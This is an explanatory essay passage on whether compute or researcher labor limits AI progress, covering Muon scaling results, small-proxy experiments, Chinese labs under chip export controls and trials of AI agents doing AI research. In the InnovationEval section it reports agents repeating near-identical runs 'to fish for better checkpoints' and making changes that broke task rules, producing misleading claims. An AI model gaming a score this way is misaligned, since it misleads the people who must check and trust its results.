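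Batch size may explain much of the disagreement. Khona and colleagues, who normally used batches of 25 million tokens, found that AdamW gets worse with very large batches while Muon holds up. Wen and colleagues chose the best batch size for each optimizer, which for AdamW could be as low as half a million tokens. They also discuss a rival benchmark in which Muon lost to other optimizers, and attribute most of the difference to that benchmark's use of batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer. Frontier laboratories need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so small experiments with small batches can understate how useful Muon would be to them.

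This explanation is uncertain because the studies also differ in architecture and tuning. Khona and colleagues used a formula to transfer learning rates between optimizers instead of searching for the best ones. They also didn't measure how much more compute AdamW would have needed to match Muon. Their runs show that Muon still helps at this scale, but not how much.

Researchers also disagree on whether Muon's advantage grows or shrinks with compute. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives a steeper scaling curve for Muon from theory and finds support in synthetic tasks and small language models. But Liu and colleagues fitted a slightly flatter curve for Muon, with an exponent of 0.052 against 0.054 for AdamW. If their curves held up to Kimi K2's scale, Muon's advantage would fall from about 2x to about 1.4x, though rounding in the published exponents alone could put the second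 figure anywhere from 1.2x to 1.7x. Gundlach and colleagues tested an older pair of optimizers, Adam and plain gradient descent, and found that Adam's advantage stayed about the same at every scale they tried, whereas the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs changed with scale.

### Making small tests more informative

The most common way to learn more from small runs is to train models at several sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to larger models. OpenAI used this method to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Moonshot used it to decide how many experts Kimi K2 should have. Its small runs showed that reaching the same loss took 1.69 times less compute with one in 48 experts active than with one in eight. These runs used roughly 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less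 than the final run.

The method requires precise measurements. On Liu and colleagues' fitted AdamW curve, 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%. Ordinary variation between runs can hide a difference that small, so a laboratory may have to repeat a test several times to detect an improvement equivalent to 10% more compute. Predicting a single model's loss is easier than telling which of two similar methods will be better at scale, because a small error in either curve can reverse their predicted ranking. Kaplan's scaling rule was wrong partly because of this kind of error.

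Hyperparameter transfer addresses the narrower problem of choosing a large model's training settings from experiments on a small one. In a wider network, each artificial neuron adds up more inputs, so the same learning rate changes its output more. A scheme called muP (maximal update parametrization) adjusts the initial weights and learning rates of different layers to compensate, so that the best settings for a narrow model also work for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run.

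Without such a rule, a good idea can fail at scale because of a bad learning rate, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the idea doesn't transfer. Jordan and colleagues say that with muP scaling, users shouldn't need to retune Muon's learning rate as models grow. But muP was designed mainly for changes in model width, and it doesn't by itself give the right settings for a longer run or a different batch size. Wen and colleagues therefore also had to include the amount of training text in their formula.

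Researchers can also reproduce the training failures of large models in small ones. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, raised the learning rate until small models had the same runaway attention scores that others had seen in large ones. They measured how the scores grew with model size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, which it did when they trained it. A similar test with Kimi K2's attention design might have exposed the problem with Muon before Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model, though nobody has shown this.

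Some small runs show warning signs that researchers can easily dismiss. SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, transforms the gradient using statistics from recent steps and then applies an AdamW-style update. To save time, the standard version refreshes the transformation only every ten steps or so. When Khona and colleagues tested it with large batches on a 621-million-parameter model, the loss fluctuated early on but then steadied, and training finished. At 8 billion parameters, the run failed. Refreshing the transformation at every step fixed the problem, but only if the calculation included the newest gradient.

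The small model's final loss alone would not have revealed this, but a researcher who investigated the jumps could have found the cause with few chips. Most of the other methods in this section also save chips through careful work, because once people work out a rule such as muP, everyone can use tests that need fewer chips.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these results concern pretraining. Laboratories now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Little public research before 2025 addressed how to predict the way such runs scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) then used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study the question for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

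They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the pass rate rises. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000.

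Some design choices raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. A method that improves quickly but has a low ceiling can score highest in a short test and still fall behind in a longer one. Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with B = 1. Method 1 has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours, while method 2 has a ceiling of 80% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. Method 1 leads by 40% to 32% after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails by about 60% to 78% after 100,000. Fitting the whole curve can reveal the difference in ceilings earlier, but only if the test runs long enough for the ceiling to affect the curve's shape.

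The result is encouraging but much weaker than those for pretraining. The prediction covered a doubling of compute within one run, whereas OpenAI extrapolated across models by a factor of 10,000. The problems also had answers that a program could check. It isn't publicly known whether the same curves predict training on long tasks, such as hours of work in a large codebase, where each attempt is expensive and success is harder to judge.

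Frontier laboratories probably know more than they publish. Ted Moskovitz of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team told Air Street Press that the team's job is to work out "how to turn compute into smarter models." Having such a team suggests that Anthropic thinks smaller experiments can inform large ones. The failure rate of the team's predictions would be better evidence, but it isn't public.

### How many experiments one frontier run buys

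A laboratory whose experimental budget equals one frontier training run can run 1,000 tests at 0.1% of frontier scale, or 10 tests at 10%. If the frontier run then grows fivefold while the experimental budget stays the same, the budget equals only a fifth of a frontier run.

| Type of test | Before | After, if tests must keep pace | After, if they need not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1,000 at 0.1% of frontier scale | 200 at 0.1% | 1,000 at 0.02% |
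| Large | 10 at 10% of frontier scale | 2 at 10% | 10 at 2% |

Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 small tests on its current budget, and its frontier run then grows fivefold. If the tests must grow in proportion, the laboratory can run only 200, and it would need five times the budget to run all 1,000. If the old test size remains informative, it can still run 1,000. If the smallest useful test grows with the square root of the frontier run, each test becomes about 2.2 times as large, and the laboratory can run about 450.

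Researchers are more useful when small experiments predict large training runs. A hundred researchers who can run 1,000 small tests can each try ten ideas. If they can run only two large tests instead, almost all of their ideas go untested, and hiring another hundred people helps only if they improve the choice of which two to test.

Laboratories use small tests to choose which ideas to test at large scale, so the accuracy of these tests matters more than their number. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ideas would help at full scale. If 8 of those 10 pass the small test, along with 5% of the other 990, about 58 ideas pass. Testing all 58, each with 10% of the compute of a frontier run, would take as much compute as 5.8 frontier runs. If better methods cut the share of bad ideas that pass to 0.5%, about 13 ideas would pass, and testing them would take 1.3 runs' worth.

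In this made-up example, skill at designing and reading small experiments saves the compute of 4.5 frontier runs, more than four times what all 1,000 small tests use. But some of that saving would be spent on improving the small tests. Wen and colleagues had to train models with each optimizer many times at each size before they trusted the comparison, so one reliable small test can require dozens of runs.

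### Which findings transfer

Small runs predict the pretraining loss of large runs well when the recipe stays the same and researchers measure the loss at several sizes. Small runs can also predict good learning rates, with muP or a fitted formula. They are usually enough to reject changes that make a model much worse at every size, but they can wrongly reject a method that only works at scale.

The size of an improvement transfers less reliably. Muon's gain was 1.35x in the speedrun, about 1.9x in Moonshot's tests and 1.1x in Wen and colleagues' largest model. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt Muon may only need to know that it helps, but anyone forecasting AI progress from small experiments also needs to know the size of the gain.

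Results can also fail to transfer to another stage of training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that Alibaba had already pretrained, and Muon did no better than Adam. On one math test, Muon scored 85.8 and Adam scored 89.8. Failures that depend on size, attention design or batch size are even harder to predict, because a small test reveals them only if someone thinks to recreate the conditions that cause them.

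Architectures are harder to judge from public evidence. In 2025, Moonshot tested a new attention mechanism in an experimental model, Kimi Linear, where it cut memory use by up to 75% on very long inputs. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company later used the mechanism in three-quarters of the attention layers of its much larger K3 model. This shows that Moonshot trusted the smaller test, but not that the gain was the same size in K3. To measure the gain there, Moonshot would have had to train K3 again without the mechanism.

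Hardly anyone can afford that kind of comparison at frontier scale. Khona and colleagues' largest comparison of Muon and AdamW used about a sixtieth of Kimi K2's compute, and no one has published a version of Kimi K2 trained with AdamW. There is even less published evidence about long agentic tasks in reinforcement learning, or about whether an improvement in pretraining still helps after the later stages of training. Laboratories may have tested these things privately. If their small experiments are as informative about these questions as they are about pretraining loss, laboratories can learn much more from their chips than the number of near-frontier runs would suggest.

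## What Chinese labs achieved with far less compute

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories could still hire skilled researchers, so the controls created a rough natural experiment with plentiful labor and limited experimental compute. These laboratories' best models have stayed within months of the leading American ones on most public measures, though they should have fallen far behind if compute were a hard limit.

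The experiment is poorly controlled. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Chinese companies also get chips by smuggling them or renting them through the cloud. They also can't hire any researcher they want. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

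### DeepSeek's chips and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek, one of the four companies in Whitfill and Wu's data, grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before US export controls began. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighboring chips at less than half the speed. The US restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

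DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts the final run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on those 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which means it omits experimental compute. It also omits salaries.

The compute left out of the $5.6 million figure could be large. The same 2,048 chips running for a year would supply about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times the final run. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this. The $5.6 million figure is good evidence that V3 was cheap to train, but it doesn't show how many experiments DeepSeek needed to work out the training method.

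### Engineering around the shortage

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, in its V2 model in May 2024. When a model generates text, each new token uses the key and value vectors of all the earlier tokens, so the chips have to store those vectors. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer. With ordinary attention, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method instead stores one compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers for position, and recovers what each head needs from it. This cuts the memory use by a factor of about 57, so a chip can serve more users or generate more attempts during reinforcement learning.

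V3 also saves computation through a very sparse mixture-of-experts design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation per token that it would if it used them all. Most layers contain 256 small experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts language models years earlier. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, and found a better way to spread tokens evenly among them.

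Sparse models are hard to run efficiently on H800s because their experts sit on different chips, and the H800 moves data between chips slowly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hides most of this delay by transferring some data while the chips process other data. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a refinement that divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can start on one group while data for the next is still arriving. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this refinement as they did with well-optimized software that lacked it.

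Here labor clearly made up for a lack of fast connections between chips and reduced the compute each experiment needed. This doesn't show that clever researchers can do without the experiments.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was a response to o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek trained R1 with its own method, GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. A common older method trains a second model to predict the scores, and GRPO saves compute by doing without that model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

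DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 10^25 FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3. Its new attention design merges the stored entries of neighboring tokens. Compared with the previous model, V3.2, it needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory when the input is a million tokens long. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months.

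### What the labs' leaders say about chips

In July 2024, a few months before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

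Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research on its next generation, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, has said the gap may be "actually widening".

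Lab leaders in China, as elsewhere, have an interest in asking for more chips. But if they believed that ingenuity had made up for the shortage, they would probably talk about it differently.

### The gap in compute and the gap in months

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. No comparable spending figure is available for DeepSeek, but there are estimates for individual models. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

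| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
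| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 five months later with about an eleventh of the training compute.

From January to May 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. By this measure, an open model has caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The highest-scoring open models in this period were Chinese.

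The true gap is probably larger, because leading American labs don't release all of their best models and Chinese labs may work harder at raising public benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattack skills alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the leading open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also did well on short tasks, but on long attacks it did worse than a mid-range closed model released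 seven months before it. A later analysis of cyber skills, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, estimates that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months.

These lags are short for such a large difference in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has as much as OpenAI had about 20 months ago. If its models trail by only four to eight months, it has made up a year or more through its own ingenuity or other people's work.

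### Ingenuity or a trail to follow

DeepSeek's published work supports the case for ingenuity. Its attention design, GRPO and communication software were original, worked at scale and saved scarce resources. Epoch AI adds that a lab short of compute can be driven to try risky ideas for saving it, while a company with much larger training runs has more to lose if a run fails.

The table offers some support for this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used slightly more training compute than the updated R1 and scored about the same, so DeepSeek's methods were at least competitive with those OpenAI used in that model. But OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away.

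The stability of the lag is hard to explain by ingenuity alone. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open AI models, the gap on Epoch AI's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1. In the CES formula with equal weights, a laboratory with the leader's labor and a tenth of its compute progresses at 55% of the leader's pace if labor and compute are perfect substitutes, 32% under Cobb-Douglas, and 18% if they are strong complements. On any of these assumptions, a laboratory working in isolation would at first fall further behind every year.

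The lag could be holding nearly steady because the laboratories behind are learning from those ahead. Diminishing returns could also stabilize it, since a laboratory that is behind has easier ideas left to find. Epoch AI weakly favors the simpler explanation that the gap in capabilities has held steady because the gap in compute has too.

Labs that are behind can learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a system that performed nearly as well within seven months. OpenAI's o1 showed other labs that training a model to reason was worth the compute. But leading labs can copy too. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

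Distillation, in the loose modern sense of training on text written by a stronger model, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax alone gathered at least 10 million exchanges. If we guess that each exchange had 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to transfer much of R1's skill to smaller models. On a difficult math contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

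Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A lab that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of tasks probably still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning itself. Distillation makes Chinese models hard to interpret as evidence, because outsiders can't tell how much of their efficiency comes from the lab's own ideas and how much from compute that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for.

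Even labs that follow the frontier seem to need many experiments. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experimental compute than on final training runs. If published methods and Claude's outputs were enough, or if careful thought could replace most tests, these companies would have little reason to use scarce chips for experiments.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

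The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues corresponds to pretraining compute needs falling about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls once some model has reached it. Its author works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI.

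The method takes a score on a benchmark index and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. Repeating this for scores from 5 to 60 on models from 2023 to 2025 gives a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. The overall estimate, which also considers other evidence, is about 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

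The interval is wide because the results for individual scores range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that a few inefficient models accounted for the result. The author removed two of them and still got 16x and 44x, and Shah withdrew that objection. He agreed that 3x was too low but still thought the estimate was too high, because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and often use more computation when answering, which the method doesn't count.

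The first model to reach a given level has often used more compute than it needed, so some of the savings in later models come from removing waste. In one of the disputed cases, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, and it used an enormous amount of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, though nobody had improved the algorithms that much in a week.

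Distillation accounts for another part. One check of the trend compares two of Alibaba's models, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the training compute. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger models in the same family, and the estimate doesn't count the compute used for those larger models.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls 20x a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would match that model after about nine months. At 60x a year it would take just under seven months, and at 3x about two years. The measured lags of four to seven months, or perhaps twice that on private tests, fit 20x or 60x much better than 3x.

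This agreement is partly circular, because models from DeepSeek and Alibaba are among those that set the efficiency records. It confirms that catching up is fast but doesn't explain why. The 20x and 60x figures also don't predict how quickly a leading laboratory would improve with the same chips and more labor, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from and has to run the experiments that fail itself.

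### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would be innovations that began at laboratories short of chips and then spread to the leading ones. Most of the big ideas have spread in the other direction, since Google and OpenAI developed Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek's methods have spread among Chinese laboratories, and Moonshot used its attention design in Kimi K2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep secret whether they have adopted these methods. A small exception is OpenAI's published design for gpt-oss-120b, which uses an older way of saving memory, although DeepSeek had described its own method more than a year earlier. OpenAI may have had other reasons for that choice.

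Where an idea came from also matters less than how much compute it took to find. If DeepSeek published how many chip-hours it used to test its attention design, including the versions that failed, outsiders could judge whether careful thought had replaced experiments or the company had run many small ones.

Changes in access could also help show whether the Chinese labs' lag depends on borrowing. If it does, it should grow within a year or so of American laboratories withholding their strongest models or effectively blocking distillation. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at cyberattack tasks, according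 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A change in the supply of chips would more directly test the view that researcher labor is the limit. American companies are building data centers faster than Chinese companies can, so the compute gap may soon widen. If Chinese labs fell no further behind with a twentieth or a fiftieth of the leaders' compute, and without more distillation, it would be hard to argue that experimental compute had been holding them back.

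## What AI agents achieve when given chips and a research question

Export controls left Chinese laboratories with many researchers and few chips. Trials of AI agents come close to the opposite case. An agent can write code and run experiments day and night, and experimenters can give it more chips than it uses. If the agent still makes little progress, it probably lacks something other than chips or working time.

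How far agents get depends heavily on whether a program can score the result.

### Speeding up small training runs

In Karpathy's overnight run, an agent used a method called autoresearch to repeatedly change and retest the training code of a small model. Some of the adjustments it found depended on one another, according to The Decoder, and a person tuning settings by hand easily misses such combinations. Twenty settings have 190 possible pairs, and testing them is tedious for a person but routine for an agent. Still, this was a single trial on one person's setup.

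Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test that the company runs every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

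The comparison between models is more informative than the factor of 52. Anthropic warns that the factor depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. Anthropic also gives no figure for a researcher who works on the task for a week.

The NanoGPT speedrun leaves much less room for improvement, because people have been improving the same code since May 2024. METR (2026) examined the 77 records that contestants had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast, and rated each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. AI agents share credit with a person for four of the records, and METR rated none of the four as deep. But one of these agents noticed that compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

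Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR says that recent human records look similar. METR also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used.

METR later ran its own trial with known budgets. Six models each started from the March 2026 record, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on chips and model use over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could reproduce by re-running their code. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

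METR calculated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At that rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. The budget at which people become better value than an agent, which METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon, was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These figures are rough, since the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs only $1,000 of human labor and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

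The agents had plenty of chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents probably used experiments inefficiently. It expects a better setup would achieve the same gains for less money but wouldn't raise the maximum gain much. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by varying a few settings. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

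Human contestants usually try out ideas on a single chip. The two METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is plausible for a contest in which a full test takes less than two minutes on eight chips, but it is weak evidence of what limits research that needs experiments near frontier scale.

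Ten agents that can each beat a person on a budget of $1,000 don't achieve ten times as much as one. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a picker who can reach only the lower apples on a tree. The agent finds these faster than a person would, but another run of the same agent then finds little left. Still, the newer models' results kept improving with more spending, and each doubling of the budget for chips and model use added a roughly similar amount.

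METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no dramatic acceleration in records for public optimization problems, although people and AI systems are finding software vulnerabilities much faster than they used to. The optimization records should be falling faster than before if agents were already finding many improvements that people miss, but laboratories may be keeping their best optimizations secret.

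### A high score that didn't transfer

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

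People chose the problem and decided how to score it, but the agents designed every experiment. On this task, cheap AI labor replaced most of the human labor and produced a much better score.

However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had optimized a score on small models, and only experiments on a large model can show whether a method works there. Hundreds more hours of agents' work on small models might have raised the score from 97% to 99% without showing whether the method worked on a large one. In this case, cheap labor made larger-scale experiments relatively more important.

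### Inventing a new training method

InnovationEval, a trial by Epoch AI, has a clear score but requires a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that an agent has to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the model has never seen. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

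Fable 5 found no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded changes that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had learned in training.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". These repeats used compute without teaching anyone anything, and the misleading claims that resulted made extra work for the people who had to check them.

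A lack of ideas can't fully explain these results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Owen and Bye were finishing their work, and both seemed to have memorized details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. Even when the agents knew what to build, they apparently still had to work out why their versions did worse.

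The comparison is hard on agents in one respect, because Owen and Bye chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours presumably produce nothing as good. A fair comparison would also need to include how often people fail and how many chips they use on failed attempts.

### Writing a research paper

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes trials, called shadow evaluations, that had no numerical target. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had to answer each question in a paper of its own, and researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as reviewers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with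 tables receives data unlike what it has seen before.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, separate credits for renting chips, and full web access. The original authors helped set budgets they thought would be enough to make real progress on the question. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for both questions, then repeated the second with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's spending figures come from R&D World.

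| Question | Model | Spent, out of $3,000 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,130 | 2 out of 6 (reject) |
| Changes in tabular data | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,235 | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Changes in tabular data | GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,000 | Its own AI reviewer rejected the drafts |

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed crashing chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with almost no technical help. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

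The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona trial, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither agent started over, although both had enough time and money to do so.

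The experiments in the two papers were too small to support the conclusions. Neither agent used all of its computational resources, so both could have run larger experiments, though a reader who saw only the papers might have blamed a shortage of chips.

The GPT-5.6 Sol run, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and only began to scale up a promising method after most of the money was gone. A larger budget would have let it continue that test. Kirgis and colleagues consider this another failure to manage resources. The $3,000 paid for running the model, which counts as research labor in the terms used earlier, so the run shows an agent running out of labor before time, not a shortage of experimental compute.

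### Agents working with people at OpenAI

In a laboratory, people can correct an agent when it makes a bad choice, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that they still often had to. Among successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

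Agents now need less help. In a November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length on their own in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

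Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those two losses would slow the team equally and its progress follows a Cobb-Douglas function, then

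**0.7^(1−a) = 0.6^a**

which gives a labor exponent *a* of about 0.41. Compute would then matter somewhat more than human staff to a team that already has agents. OpenAI's spending on salaries and research compute in 2024 gave the same exponent, but the match is probably a coincidence. The trade was hypothetical, and medians from two separate questions may not describe the same person's preferences.

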